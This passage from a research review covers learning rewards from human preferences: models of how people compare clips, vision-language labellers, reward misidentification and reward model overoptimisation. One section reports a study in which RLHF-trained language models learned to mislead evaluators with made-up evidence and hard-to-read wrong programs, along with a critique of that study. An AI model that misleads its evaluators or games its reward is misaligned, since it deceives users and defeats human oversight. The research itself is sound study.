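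Without augmentation, the agent did not learn an effective policy in 100,000 steps. With the plain crop and no extra loss, it outperformed CURL, a mixture of losses from the automatic search, and DrQ, which had performed best in simulation. The task is easy, since the arm only has to reach, without moving any object. Even so, the reward took a good deal of manual work. The researchers located the cube by its colour in a calibrated overhead camera image, which is the kind of hand-written feature that a learned representation is supposed to replace.

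Bagatella and colleagues distinguish their method, TD-JEPA, from learned world models such as V-JEPA 2 (Assran et al., 2025), which plan how to reach a goal when they receive one and have no policies ready for arbitrary rewards. They tested TD-JEPA only in simulation and name large datasets from real robots as a natural next step.

### Who chose the environments and the rewards

The theory concerns whether a representation supports every reward, but a benchmark can test only the rewards its designers wrote, typically four to eight for each environment. For the walker, these are standing, walking, running and flipping, which all depend on the position and movement of its body. An encoder that predicts movement well will tend to keep that information. Such an encoder might not keep the information needed to reward noticing a loose screw on the drawer's rail, because the screw may not affect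 how anything moves until it jams the drawer. Rakelly and colleagues found failures by building environments in which a particular training task was likely to make the encoder drop something important, but few benchmarks do this.

The benchmarks also make the reward easier to identify than it would be from human feedback. The simulator computes an exact reward for as many states as the regression needs, including those with the highest reward. A person would have to assign these values by hand or compare clips so that a reward model could infer them. Both methods introduce errors that the zero-shot scores above don't include.

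A designer also cannot assume that a result will carry over to an untested environment. Results differed even among these benchmarks, which are far more similar to one another than to a real environment such as a kitchen. Cropping images was essential on the robot arm but harmful on Atari, and regularised latent dynamics prediction performed best on one collection of narrow data but trailed other methods on another.

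## Studies of how people compare behaviour

In 2017, human evaluators approved a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, because the camera image did not show depth. OpenAI concluded that learning from human preferences can work only as well as the evaluators' sense of what correct behaviour looks like. OpenAI's account gives no error rate and does not explain what people consider when both clips show everything they need.

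### Reward collected or mistakes avoided

The loss that Christiano and colleagues used assumes that people compare clips by their partial return, the sum of the rewards collected in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge by regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best the agent could have done. In one of the paper's examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape carries a penalty, so the partial return model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car that is about to crash.

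Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$. If every action has only one possible outcome, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

The partial return model is the Bradley–Terry model. The regret model keeps its logistic function but replaces the difference in returns with a difference in regret:

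$$ P_{\text{regret}}[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2)-\text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}$$

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Suppose a van starts four steps from the goal, so the best possible return is −4. The table shows three clips of two steps each. In the third clip, the van picks up a coin in the final cell that adds 1 to the return.

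| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best return from the final cell | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| two steps towards the goal | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| two steps away from it | −2 | −6 | 4 |
| two steps away, with a coin | −1 | −6 | 3 |

The partial return model predicts that people will choose between the first two clips at random, while the regret model predicts that 98 percent will choose the first. With the coin, the partial return model predicts that 73 percent will prefer the van that drives away from the goal and collects the coin, while the regret model predicts that 95 percent will prefer the van that drives towards the goal.

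When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum of $V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ over the steps of the clip, where $Q^*$ is the best expected return after taking the action. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Judging by regret reveals more than judging by outcomes. In the earlier example of a gentle and a hard pull on the drawer, even error-free comparisons of outcomes could not reveal which pull was better, whereas a person who judges by regret prefers the better pull even in a clip where it turns out badly. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the set of best policies, whether or not the person makes errors.

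The drawback is that the person must know how well the agent could have done. Leike and colleagues argued for reward modelling on the assumption that judging an outcome is easier than producing it, but a person who has to recognise the best available action needs some of the agent's skill. The learning program has a similar problem, because $V^*$ depends on the reward it is learning. Knox and colleagues estimate $V^*$ from the successor features of policies prepared in advance, taking roughly the best return that any of those policies achieves. This is slower than fitting partial returns, and it requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, of which they used six.

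### The delivery experiment

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars in the game, and hitting a sheep cost 50. Ordinary road cost 1 per step and brick cost 2, while a coin added 1 and a roadblock subtracted 1. After some practice, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long.

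The researchers removed 58 people who scored poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. This left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

| Prediction | Average loss per answer |
|---|---|
| always 50 percent | 0.69 |
| partial return | 0.62 |
| regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the answers better, but neither model predicted them well. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to always giving 57 percent probability to the answer the person chose, and a loss of 0.62 is equivalent to giving it 54 percent. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since both models have a loss of at least 0.69 on every answer of "same".

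Knox and colleagues also found that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed than before, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is more direct evidence that people look beyond the rewards in the clip, because it doesn't depend on the exact formula for regret.

The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. With training sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model more often produced a policy within about 10 percent of the best. With several hundred or more, both models always did. Knox and colleagues helped the partial return model by adding 375 comparisons chosen to correct its weaknesses. Before that, it did worse than random behaviour. But they also deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, which are useful for telling the models apart but may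 be less common in the clips that an agent produces during training.

The people in the delivery experiment also knew the rules and could see the whole map. Someone who watches a robot arm for two seconds may have little idea what the best action was, and the experiment cannot show how such a person chooses.

### Teaching people to choose as the model assumes

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. Christiano and colleagues had already done this informally when they told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in controlled experiments. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model fitted to people's judgements.

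The experiments used the delivery grid again and assigned people to groups at random. Some people saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities before they compared any clips. A third set received no extra information or training, but each group within it answered a different question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

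| Change | Target model | People in the group | Answers moved towards the target | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number shown on screen | partial return | 39 | yes | yes |
| number shown on screen | regret | 43 | yes | yes |
| training, same grid | partial return | 10 | yes | no, it got worse |
| training, same grid | regret | 10 | yes | yes |
| training, then a new grid | partial return | 10 | yes | yes |
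| training, then a new grid | regret | 10 | no | yes |
| different question | partial return | 9 | yes, slightly | yes |
| different question | regret | 9 | not significantly | yes |

The first method is only a test of principle, because the program needs the true reward to calculate the numbers on the screen. The results in the last column also come from comparing performance curves by eye, not from a statistical test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think regret training failed to carry over to the new grid because calculating regret and then learning new rules tired people out. Regret training also had less room to help, because even without training, people's answers in the new grid fitted the regret model better than the trained group's answers fitted partial return. This supports the earlier finding in a second environment, although many of the same researchers ran both studies.

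Small changes in wording can also have unintended effects. In another version of the grid, tunnels sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them think about where the van ended up as well as the rewards on the way. Answers did not shift in that direction by a statistically significant amount, but they did shift significantly towards regret, which does not depend on whether the van was lucky.

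One objection is that this changes the person to suit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward. This holds in their experiments because they told everyone what the reward was. It is harder to establish when the person's own wishes are the only standard. An owner who cares whether the robot was careless with the drawer couldn't say so if asked only about immediate outcomes. The learned reward might then fit the owner's wishes worse, even though it fit the answers better.

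The objection isn't a reason to leave people alone, however, because every question has some wording. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system, and they compare collecting preferences to designing a survey. They also suggest collecting answers to more than one question. For example, a person can say both that winning the lottery is better than losing and that buying a ticket is a bad decision. A program can use both statements if each is labelled with the question it answers.

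### When people approve wrong answers

The delivery experiments measure how people choose between clips, most of which were generated by random movements. An agent trained on people's approval may behave in ways that are harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models, each with about seven billion parameters. They compared each model's outputs before and after it was trained on a reward that imitated human judgement.

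In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on test cases of their own. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model had produced the output. They judged one output at a time, whereas people in most of the work described so far compared two.

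For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons of chatbot answers. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

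| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. With the specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing between two answers. Their error rate was already close to chance before the training, so three minutes may have been too short for the task.

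The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, but the wrong programs now passed those tests and were harder to read. In one case, a program that passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests misled evaluators, although they easily found the fault in an earlier version that passed 58.3 percent. On the questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. This looks like what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

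As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding output that was actually correct. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned how far the result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. In the ICLR Blogposts version, they added that they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

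Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard procedure, but the review undermines that claim. People did accept these wrong answers and programs, so the figures are still evidence that people can be misled in this way. They are weaker evidence of how often normal training produces a model that misleads people.

### Agreement, ties and unusable answers

If people disagree about which behaviour is better, a reward model fitted to their pooled answers may match none of their individual preferences. Even when people agree, they may be wrong. On the programming task, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' judgements, but only 0.49 between those judgements and whether the program was correct. If the evaluators' errors had been independent, the correlation between their judgements would have been only about 0.24, the square of 0.49. They must have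 shared many of their mistakes, presumably because they tried similar simple tests.

A majority vote among several people reduces the effect of individual slips but doesn't remove shared mistakes. The reward based on two easy tests had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgement, nearly as high as the correlation between two people's judgements. A designer who checked this reward only by its agreement with people would have considered it a good substitute for their judgement.

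Exclusion rates also indicate how reliable the answers are. Knox and colleagues removed 65 percent of the people they recruited. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 19 of 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the experiment on wording. Of the 85 people who passed Knox and colleagues' test of the rules, 35 still preferred hitting a sheep at least once. Excluding people for a single such answer is strict, because they may have pressed the wrong key. Someone who does so in 5 percent of comparisons and sees five pairs that test for this preference has a 23 percent chance of being excluded.

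Removing these people makes it easier to study how attentive people choose, but the published losses then describe only a selected group. A company that collects comparisons for a new task may not know which answers are wrong, except in pairs where one clip is obviously worse.

Researchers also handle undecided answers differently. Knox and colleagues, like Christiano and colleagues, count "same" as half a vote for each clip and drop "can't tell". Some later work uses one label for both equally good clips and clips the labeller cannot compare, and leaves all these pairs out of the loss. Leaving a pair out, unlike splitting the vote, allows the reward model to rate one clip far above the other. An agent that plans with this reward may then act on a difference that no labeller expressed.

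Pooling people's answers usually removes their disagreements from the data. Knox and colleagues call the assumption that different people's preferences can simply be combined convenient but flawed. In the follow-up, people in the same group compared different pairs, apart from one pair used to check attention. This covers more behaviour for the same money, but makes it difficult to tell whether two people want different things or one of them has made a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model outputs a range of values, which can indicate that something is missing from the data, but a designer needs repeated answers to the same pairs to find out what.

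### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can make the comparisons in place of a person. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give such a model two images drawn from the agent's recent experience and a written goal, such as opening a drawer. The model picks the image that is closer to the goal, and a reward model is fitted to these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. RL-VLM-F (2024) works in much the same way.

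The main advantage is that no person has to watch the agent, so the program can easily keep collecting new labels throughout training. Unlike a synthetic labeller, the model also doesn't need access to the true reward or the simulator's internal state.

Chen and colleagues tested ten models on ten tasks, with 100 image pairs per task. The correct answer was positive for half of the pairs and negative for the rest, so guessing would score about 0.50. The table shows six of the models.

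| Model | Accuracy, opening a drawer | Lowest and highest accuracy over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.70–0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.67 | 0.50–0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.65 | 0.60–0.81 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 0.54 | 0.52–0.90 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 0.50–0.54 |
| CLIP | 0.07 | 0.07–0.67 |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, accuracy varies so much between tasks that one task is not enough to judge a labeller. Phi-3.5 Vision was right 90 percent of the time when the task was to milk a cow in the video game Minecraft, but barely better than chance on the drawer task.

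The errors also differ from people's occasional mistakes. Gemma scored exactly 0.50 on seven of the ten tasks, the score a model would get by giving the same answer to every question. CLIP, an older model that only measures how well an image matches a description, got 93 of the 100 drawer pairs wrong. A reward model fitted to those labels would tend to reward the agent for moving away from the goal, and collecting more of them would only strengthen that tendency.

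Moderately accurate labels can be enough to train a successful agent. Even the best labeller in the table got 16 of the 100 drawer pairs wrong, yet agents trained with Chen and colleagues' method opened the drawer in every test, as did those trained with RL-VLM-F. In the cow-milking task, Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for agents trained on a detailed hand-written reward. These figures come from three training runs per task, with five attempts by the best saved version of each agent. Choosing that version requires a measure of real success, which a designer may not have for a new task.

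Chen and colleagues compare single images because they consider the models less reliable with several images or video. But a still image of a half-open drawer doesn't show whether the drawer is opening or closing. Some goals can't be expressed as a ranking of single images. If an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring, no position is closer to the goal than any other. In a test of this kind, the agent didn't learn the task from a reward for each position, but it did when a second network compared the current image with an earlier one and rewarded progress between them.

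A written goal brings back part of the need to anticipate bad behaviour, which comparisons were meant to remove. A person who sees a robot smash a drawer can object even if they hadn't anticipated it, but a vision-language model prompted only to check for an open drawer may rate the behaviour as good. The model also receives the same camera image as a person would, so a robot hand placed in front of an object could mislead it too.

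## Experiments that test learned reward models

Reward models can fail even when their training labels are correct. In a 2017 Pong experiment, a reward model trained on error-free preference labels still produced an agent that rallied endlessly. Researchers who study such failures usually know the true reward because they use it to generate synthetic labels.

Designers who lack the true reward usually rely on held-out accuracy. They set some comparisons aside, fit the reward model to the rest, and count how often it predicts the human's preferences in the held-out comparisons. This doesn't test the reward model on behaviour unlike any in the comparisons.

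### Fitting the wrong cause

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In the second task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, it scratches an itch on a person's arm. The researchers trained an expert agent on the true reward, then replaced a proportion of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This gave them 324 attempts of very mixed quality. A program compared every pair by true return, making 52,326 comparisons.

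They fitted a reward model to these answers with the Bradley–Terry loss and trained a policy on it for a million steps. They trained another policy on the true reward for comparison.

| Task and held-out accuracy | Policy trained on | Predicted return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 96.6% | learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | true reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding, 97.6% | learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
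| | true reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch scratching, 92.8% | learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | true reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

On every task, the reward model gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one. The problem was therefore in the reward, not the learning algorithm. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that the model fits its comparisons but has learned the wrong cause of the preferences.

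The feeding robot shows how this happens. In nearly all recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose the signed distance is 10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 when it is 10 cm behind. In the recordings, a smaller number almost always meant a better attempt, so the reward model learned to reward smaller numbers. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Comparisons from the same recordings could hardly reveal the mistake, because few included a spoon behind a head.

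In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. The reward model had correctly rated attempts with a folded arm below attempts that reached the target. But faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the recordings, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. The spinning arm moved much faster than any arm in the recordings, so even with a small weight, speed outweighed everything else in the predicted reward.

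More comparisons helped some tasks much more than others. With 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, the feeding robot's success rate was 6, 44 and 60 percent. On Reacher, the success rate was only 4, 5 and 10 percent, and the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Misidentification isn't inevitable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the two larger datasets produced reward models that roughly agreed with the true reward. All these figures are averages of only three runs.

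### Irrelevant inputs, wrong answers and hidden food

Tien and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. The Reacher reward model received the angles and speeds of the joints, although the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses. Removing these irrelevant inputs greatly improved the agent's performance, which fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help the feeding robot, because its reward model misused a relevant input, the distance from spoon to mouth.

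In the itch-scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model received all of this information but never learned to combine it, even with more data and a larger network. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added a hand-designed input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched.

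In a test of the effect of errors in the answers, the program chose between attempts with Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better one. This changed fewer than 3 percent of the answers. Held-out accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse, and adding more noisy comparisons seemed to make them worse still. One reward model that correctly predicted 99.5 percent of the validation answers led to a worse policy than another, trained on less data, that predicted 98.5 percent. Errors of this kind are useful in the proofs that assume unlimited comparisons, but with a finite dataset and a neural network they made the policies worse.

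The largest effect came from hiding part of the state. The feeding reward depends on whether food ends up in the mouth or on the floor. The robot succeeded in 97 percent of attempts when the reward model received this information and in 4 percent when it did not. In the second case, it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Success was only 60 percent in the main experiment, so results on this task vary between set-ups, but not by enough to explain a fall to 4 percent. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food. An agent can therefore do a task without information that its reward model needs, and a designer who chooses observations by testing whether an agent can do the task may leave that information out.

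### When nobody can answer new questions

Fresh comparisons would probably correct some of these errors, since a person would object to a spoon behind the head, but many designers have only a fixed dataset. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks to study this case. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, still water is a sign of success, so a reward model may learn to reward still water, which the agent can get by standing anywhere. In another task, the agent should fetch a key, which is usually yellow during training but can be any colour during the test. The researchers limited low-return attempts to a tenth of the data because failures are costly in practice and therefore rare in real recordings.

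An ordinary reward model led to failure in 6 of 25 runs. Which runs failed depended on the random seed, so a designer who trained once would usually have seen nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues proposed a method that chooses the most informative attempts and asks a labeller to place each one in a ranked list, which shows how it compares with every other attempt on the list. It failed in 2 of 25 runs, a difference that is suggestive but not statistically significant ($p=0.082$). Choosing informative pairs without building the list failed in 6 of 25 runs, no better than choosing at random.

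Ordinary training needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as the method. The researchers describe this as ten times the data, but they count only the 150 comparisons their method started with. It used another 150 for the ranking, so the ratio is closer to five. The researchers also kept errors in the answers rare, and a ranked list could be sensitive to errors because one wrong placement implies many wrong comparisons.

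### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

Leike and colleagues argued that one advantage of reward modelling is that a better learning algorithm can later replace the old one. This assumes that the finished reward model can train an agent from scratch. Most experiments don't test this assumption, because they evaluate the agent that learned alongside the reward model. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them, starting from random behaviour, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023).

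An experiment on HalfCheetah used 2,000 synthetic comparisons in every run but varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of questions, up to 8 million steps in total. For each amount of training, it produced ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. As the original agents trained for longer, they performed better, but the new agents performed worse. Choosing a reward model by its original agent's performance would therefore have tended to select a poor one.

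The likely reason, which McKinney and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is the range of behaviour that the comparisons covered. An agent that practises for longer between rounds soon runs well, so nearly all the clips show good running. In the training runs with 1 million steps, the clips ranged from bad to good. The original agent was already past its clumsy stage and needed guidance only near its current behaviour, where new comparisons kept correcting the reward. A new agent starts out clumsy, but the reward model was trained on few comparisons between clumsy attempts. If the hypothesis is right, the Atari reward models of 2017, which were trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, may have had the same weakness.

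Failures are described as frequent, but the results reported for HalfCheetah are average returns, not a failure rate. The spread is clearer in a second environment, a 20-by-20 grid divided into an inside and an outside room, where the agent earns reward for staying inside. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The original agents had rarely gone outside, so the comparisons hardly constrained the reward there, and the network sometimes gave an outside cell a higher reward than any cell inside. Averaging five reward models removed the problem in all 20 runs, because the five rarely overestimated the same outside cells. Averaging made little difference to the original agents, so testing only them would not have shown its benefit.

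Extra practice did not harm the new agents in a smaller grid, so the HalfCheetah result may not generalize. A reward model's failure to train new agents also doesn't matter to someone who needs only the original policy and can discard the reward model. But McKinney and colleagues argue that a method with this failure has learned a policy, not a reward. This matters if the owner later wants to check the robot's goal or train a different robot for the same job.

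### How far optimisation can go

These experiments show that optimising a reward model can fail, but not how much optimisation is safe. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed the true quality of a very large number of answers. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the result with the gold model.

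They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This moves the choice of answers away from the original policy by a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 3.6 for $n=100$. The other way was ordinary reinforcement learning. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

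$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first and $\beta$ how soon it turns down. With the illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at 1 when $d=2$, which means picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 raises $d$ to 3 and lowers the score to 0.75. The small reward model's own score keeps rising, so it doesn't show that the peak has passed. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

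Random error in the reward model cannot explain the downturn by itself. If the model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the true reward would keep rising, by half as much as the score. The researchers think the downturn comes mainly from answers unlike any in the training pairs. For instance, if longer answers were better in every training pair, a reward model might keep favouring length after it stops helping.

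Policies could be optimised further against larger reward models before the gold score fell. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Adding a KL penalty, the common precaution against reward hacking, did not change the gold score at any given distance from the original policy. It only made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

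This work is several model generations old, but the same curve shape has appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline, so length can't fully explain it.

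The gold model is also a weak point of the design. It uses the same kind of network as the models fitted to it, so they may share mistakes that a person would not make. The experiment measures only the gap between a reward model and the labels it was trained on. If those labels differ from what people want, the real loss would be larger than the curve shows.

### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their formula, the best achievable gain in true reward grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from its starting point.

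They derive this in a simplified model. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. A dataset of $M$ pairs contains at most $2M$ different answers. It carries no information about any other answer, so a policy that picks one of those does no better than average. The policy can at most pick the best suitable answer among the $2M$, and the highest of many normal draws rises very slowly as the number of draws grows. The KL budget sets a separate limit, since a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate on the best answers. Together, these limits give

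$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The table sets $\sigma$ and $p$ to 1 and assumes that $K$ is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Upper bound on the gain | KL budget beyond which the bound stops rising |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 14.5 |

Increasing the number of comparisons tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000, raises the bound by 11 percent. With a KL budget of 5, the bound would be 3.16 in all three rows, so the extra comparisons would not raise it. In practice, the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase, because a smaller budget wastes comparisons and a larger one lets the policy exploit errors that the data cannot correct.

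The bound holds for any method of fitting the reward model, because the proof is about the information in the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and reward models whose gain grows at the same rate, so the rate can't be improved within this theoretical model. But the theoretical model makes the strong assumption that rewards are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A real reward model is useful because it generalises from the answers people judged to similar ones.

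The experiments suggest that real data nevertheless behave in much the same way. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to these labels. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached on 128 new prompts. With the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. When random errors changed a third of the labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ still accounted for about 95 percent.

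This is good evidence that the returns from more comparisons diminish very quickly. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because plain $\log M$ accounted for 99.0 percent, and the square root did significantly better only with the larger reward models and error-free labels. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the result may not hold for someone who collects more answers about the same prompts. They also used the gold score to find each peak, which a designer could not do. They name human preferences and actual policy training as the next things to test.

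### A robot that plans against its reward model

A robot that plans may search for a high score many times a second, whereas best-of-$n$ sampling chooses once. In the preprint *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how this repeated search affects the true reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

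Their planner starts from a policy trained to imitate good recorded behaviour, the cloned policy. At each step:

1. It takes the actions that the cloned policy would choose over the next 20 steps and makes 256 noisy variations of them.
2. It simulates each variation and adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts.
3. It averages the 256 variations, giving more weight to those with higher predicted returns.
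4. The robot carries out the first action of the average, and the planner starts again.

The weight of a variation with predicted return $\hat J$ is proportional to $e^{\hat J/\lambda}$. A high temperature $\lambda$ gives nearly equal weights, while a low one puts almost all the weight on the top-scoring plan. Bakshi and Bose call $\lambda=3$ gentle search and $\lambda=0.01$ hard search. The planner used an exact simulator in the main experiments, so its predictions of what would happen were never wrong. (The decline also appeared with a learned dynamics model, which search can exploit in its own right.)

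The reward models for HalfCheetah and Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, used 2,000 comparisons from crowd workers, who agreed with the true ranking on 73 percent of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64 percent for Hopper. The reward models for two Meta-World tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate, used either 500 synthetic comparisons or 300 comparisons by one of the researchers, who did not know the true returns. The table gives the true return after hard search, with the number of successful runs in brackets where the preprint reports it.

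| Reward used in the search | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no search, cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,111 (10 of 10) |
| true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |
| learned, crowd or synthetic labels | 262 | 356 | 504 (11 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
| learned, 300 labels from one researcher | not tested | not tested | 216 (0 of 20) | 1,066 |

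In all four tasks, hard search with a learned reward did worse than no search. The drop was largest in the drawer task with human labels, where the return was 76 percent lower. The arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle, and the drawer never opened. Held-out accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 across the tasks and was highest for the reward model used in this drawer task. The Hopper result is less clear because hard search hurt performance there even with the true reward, since 20-step plans end before the hopper falls.

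The human labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 percent of the pairs that the researcher decided, so the problem seems to lie in the 55 of 300 pairs that the researcher marked "can't tell". Training treated these as ties, which pulls the two predicted returns in each pair together. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they left out 55 pairs at random, but it never opened the drawer when they instead left out the 55 close pairs marked "can't tell" and put the rest in true order.

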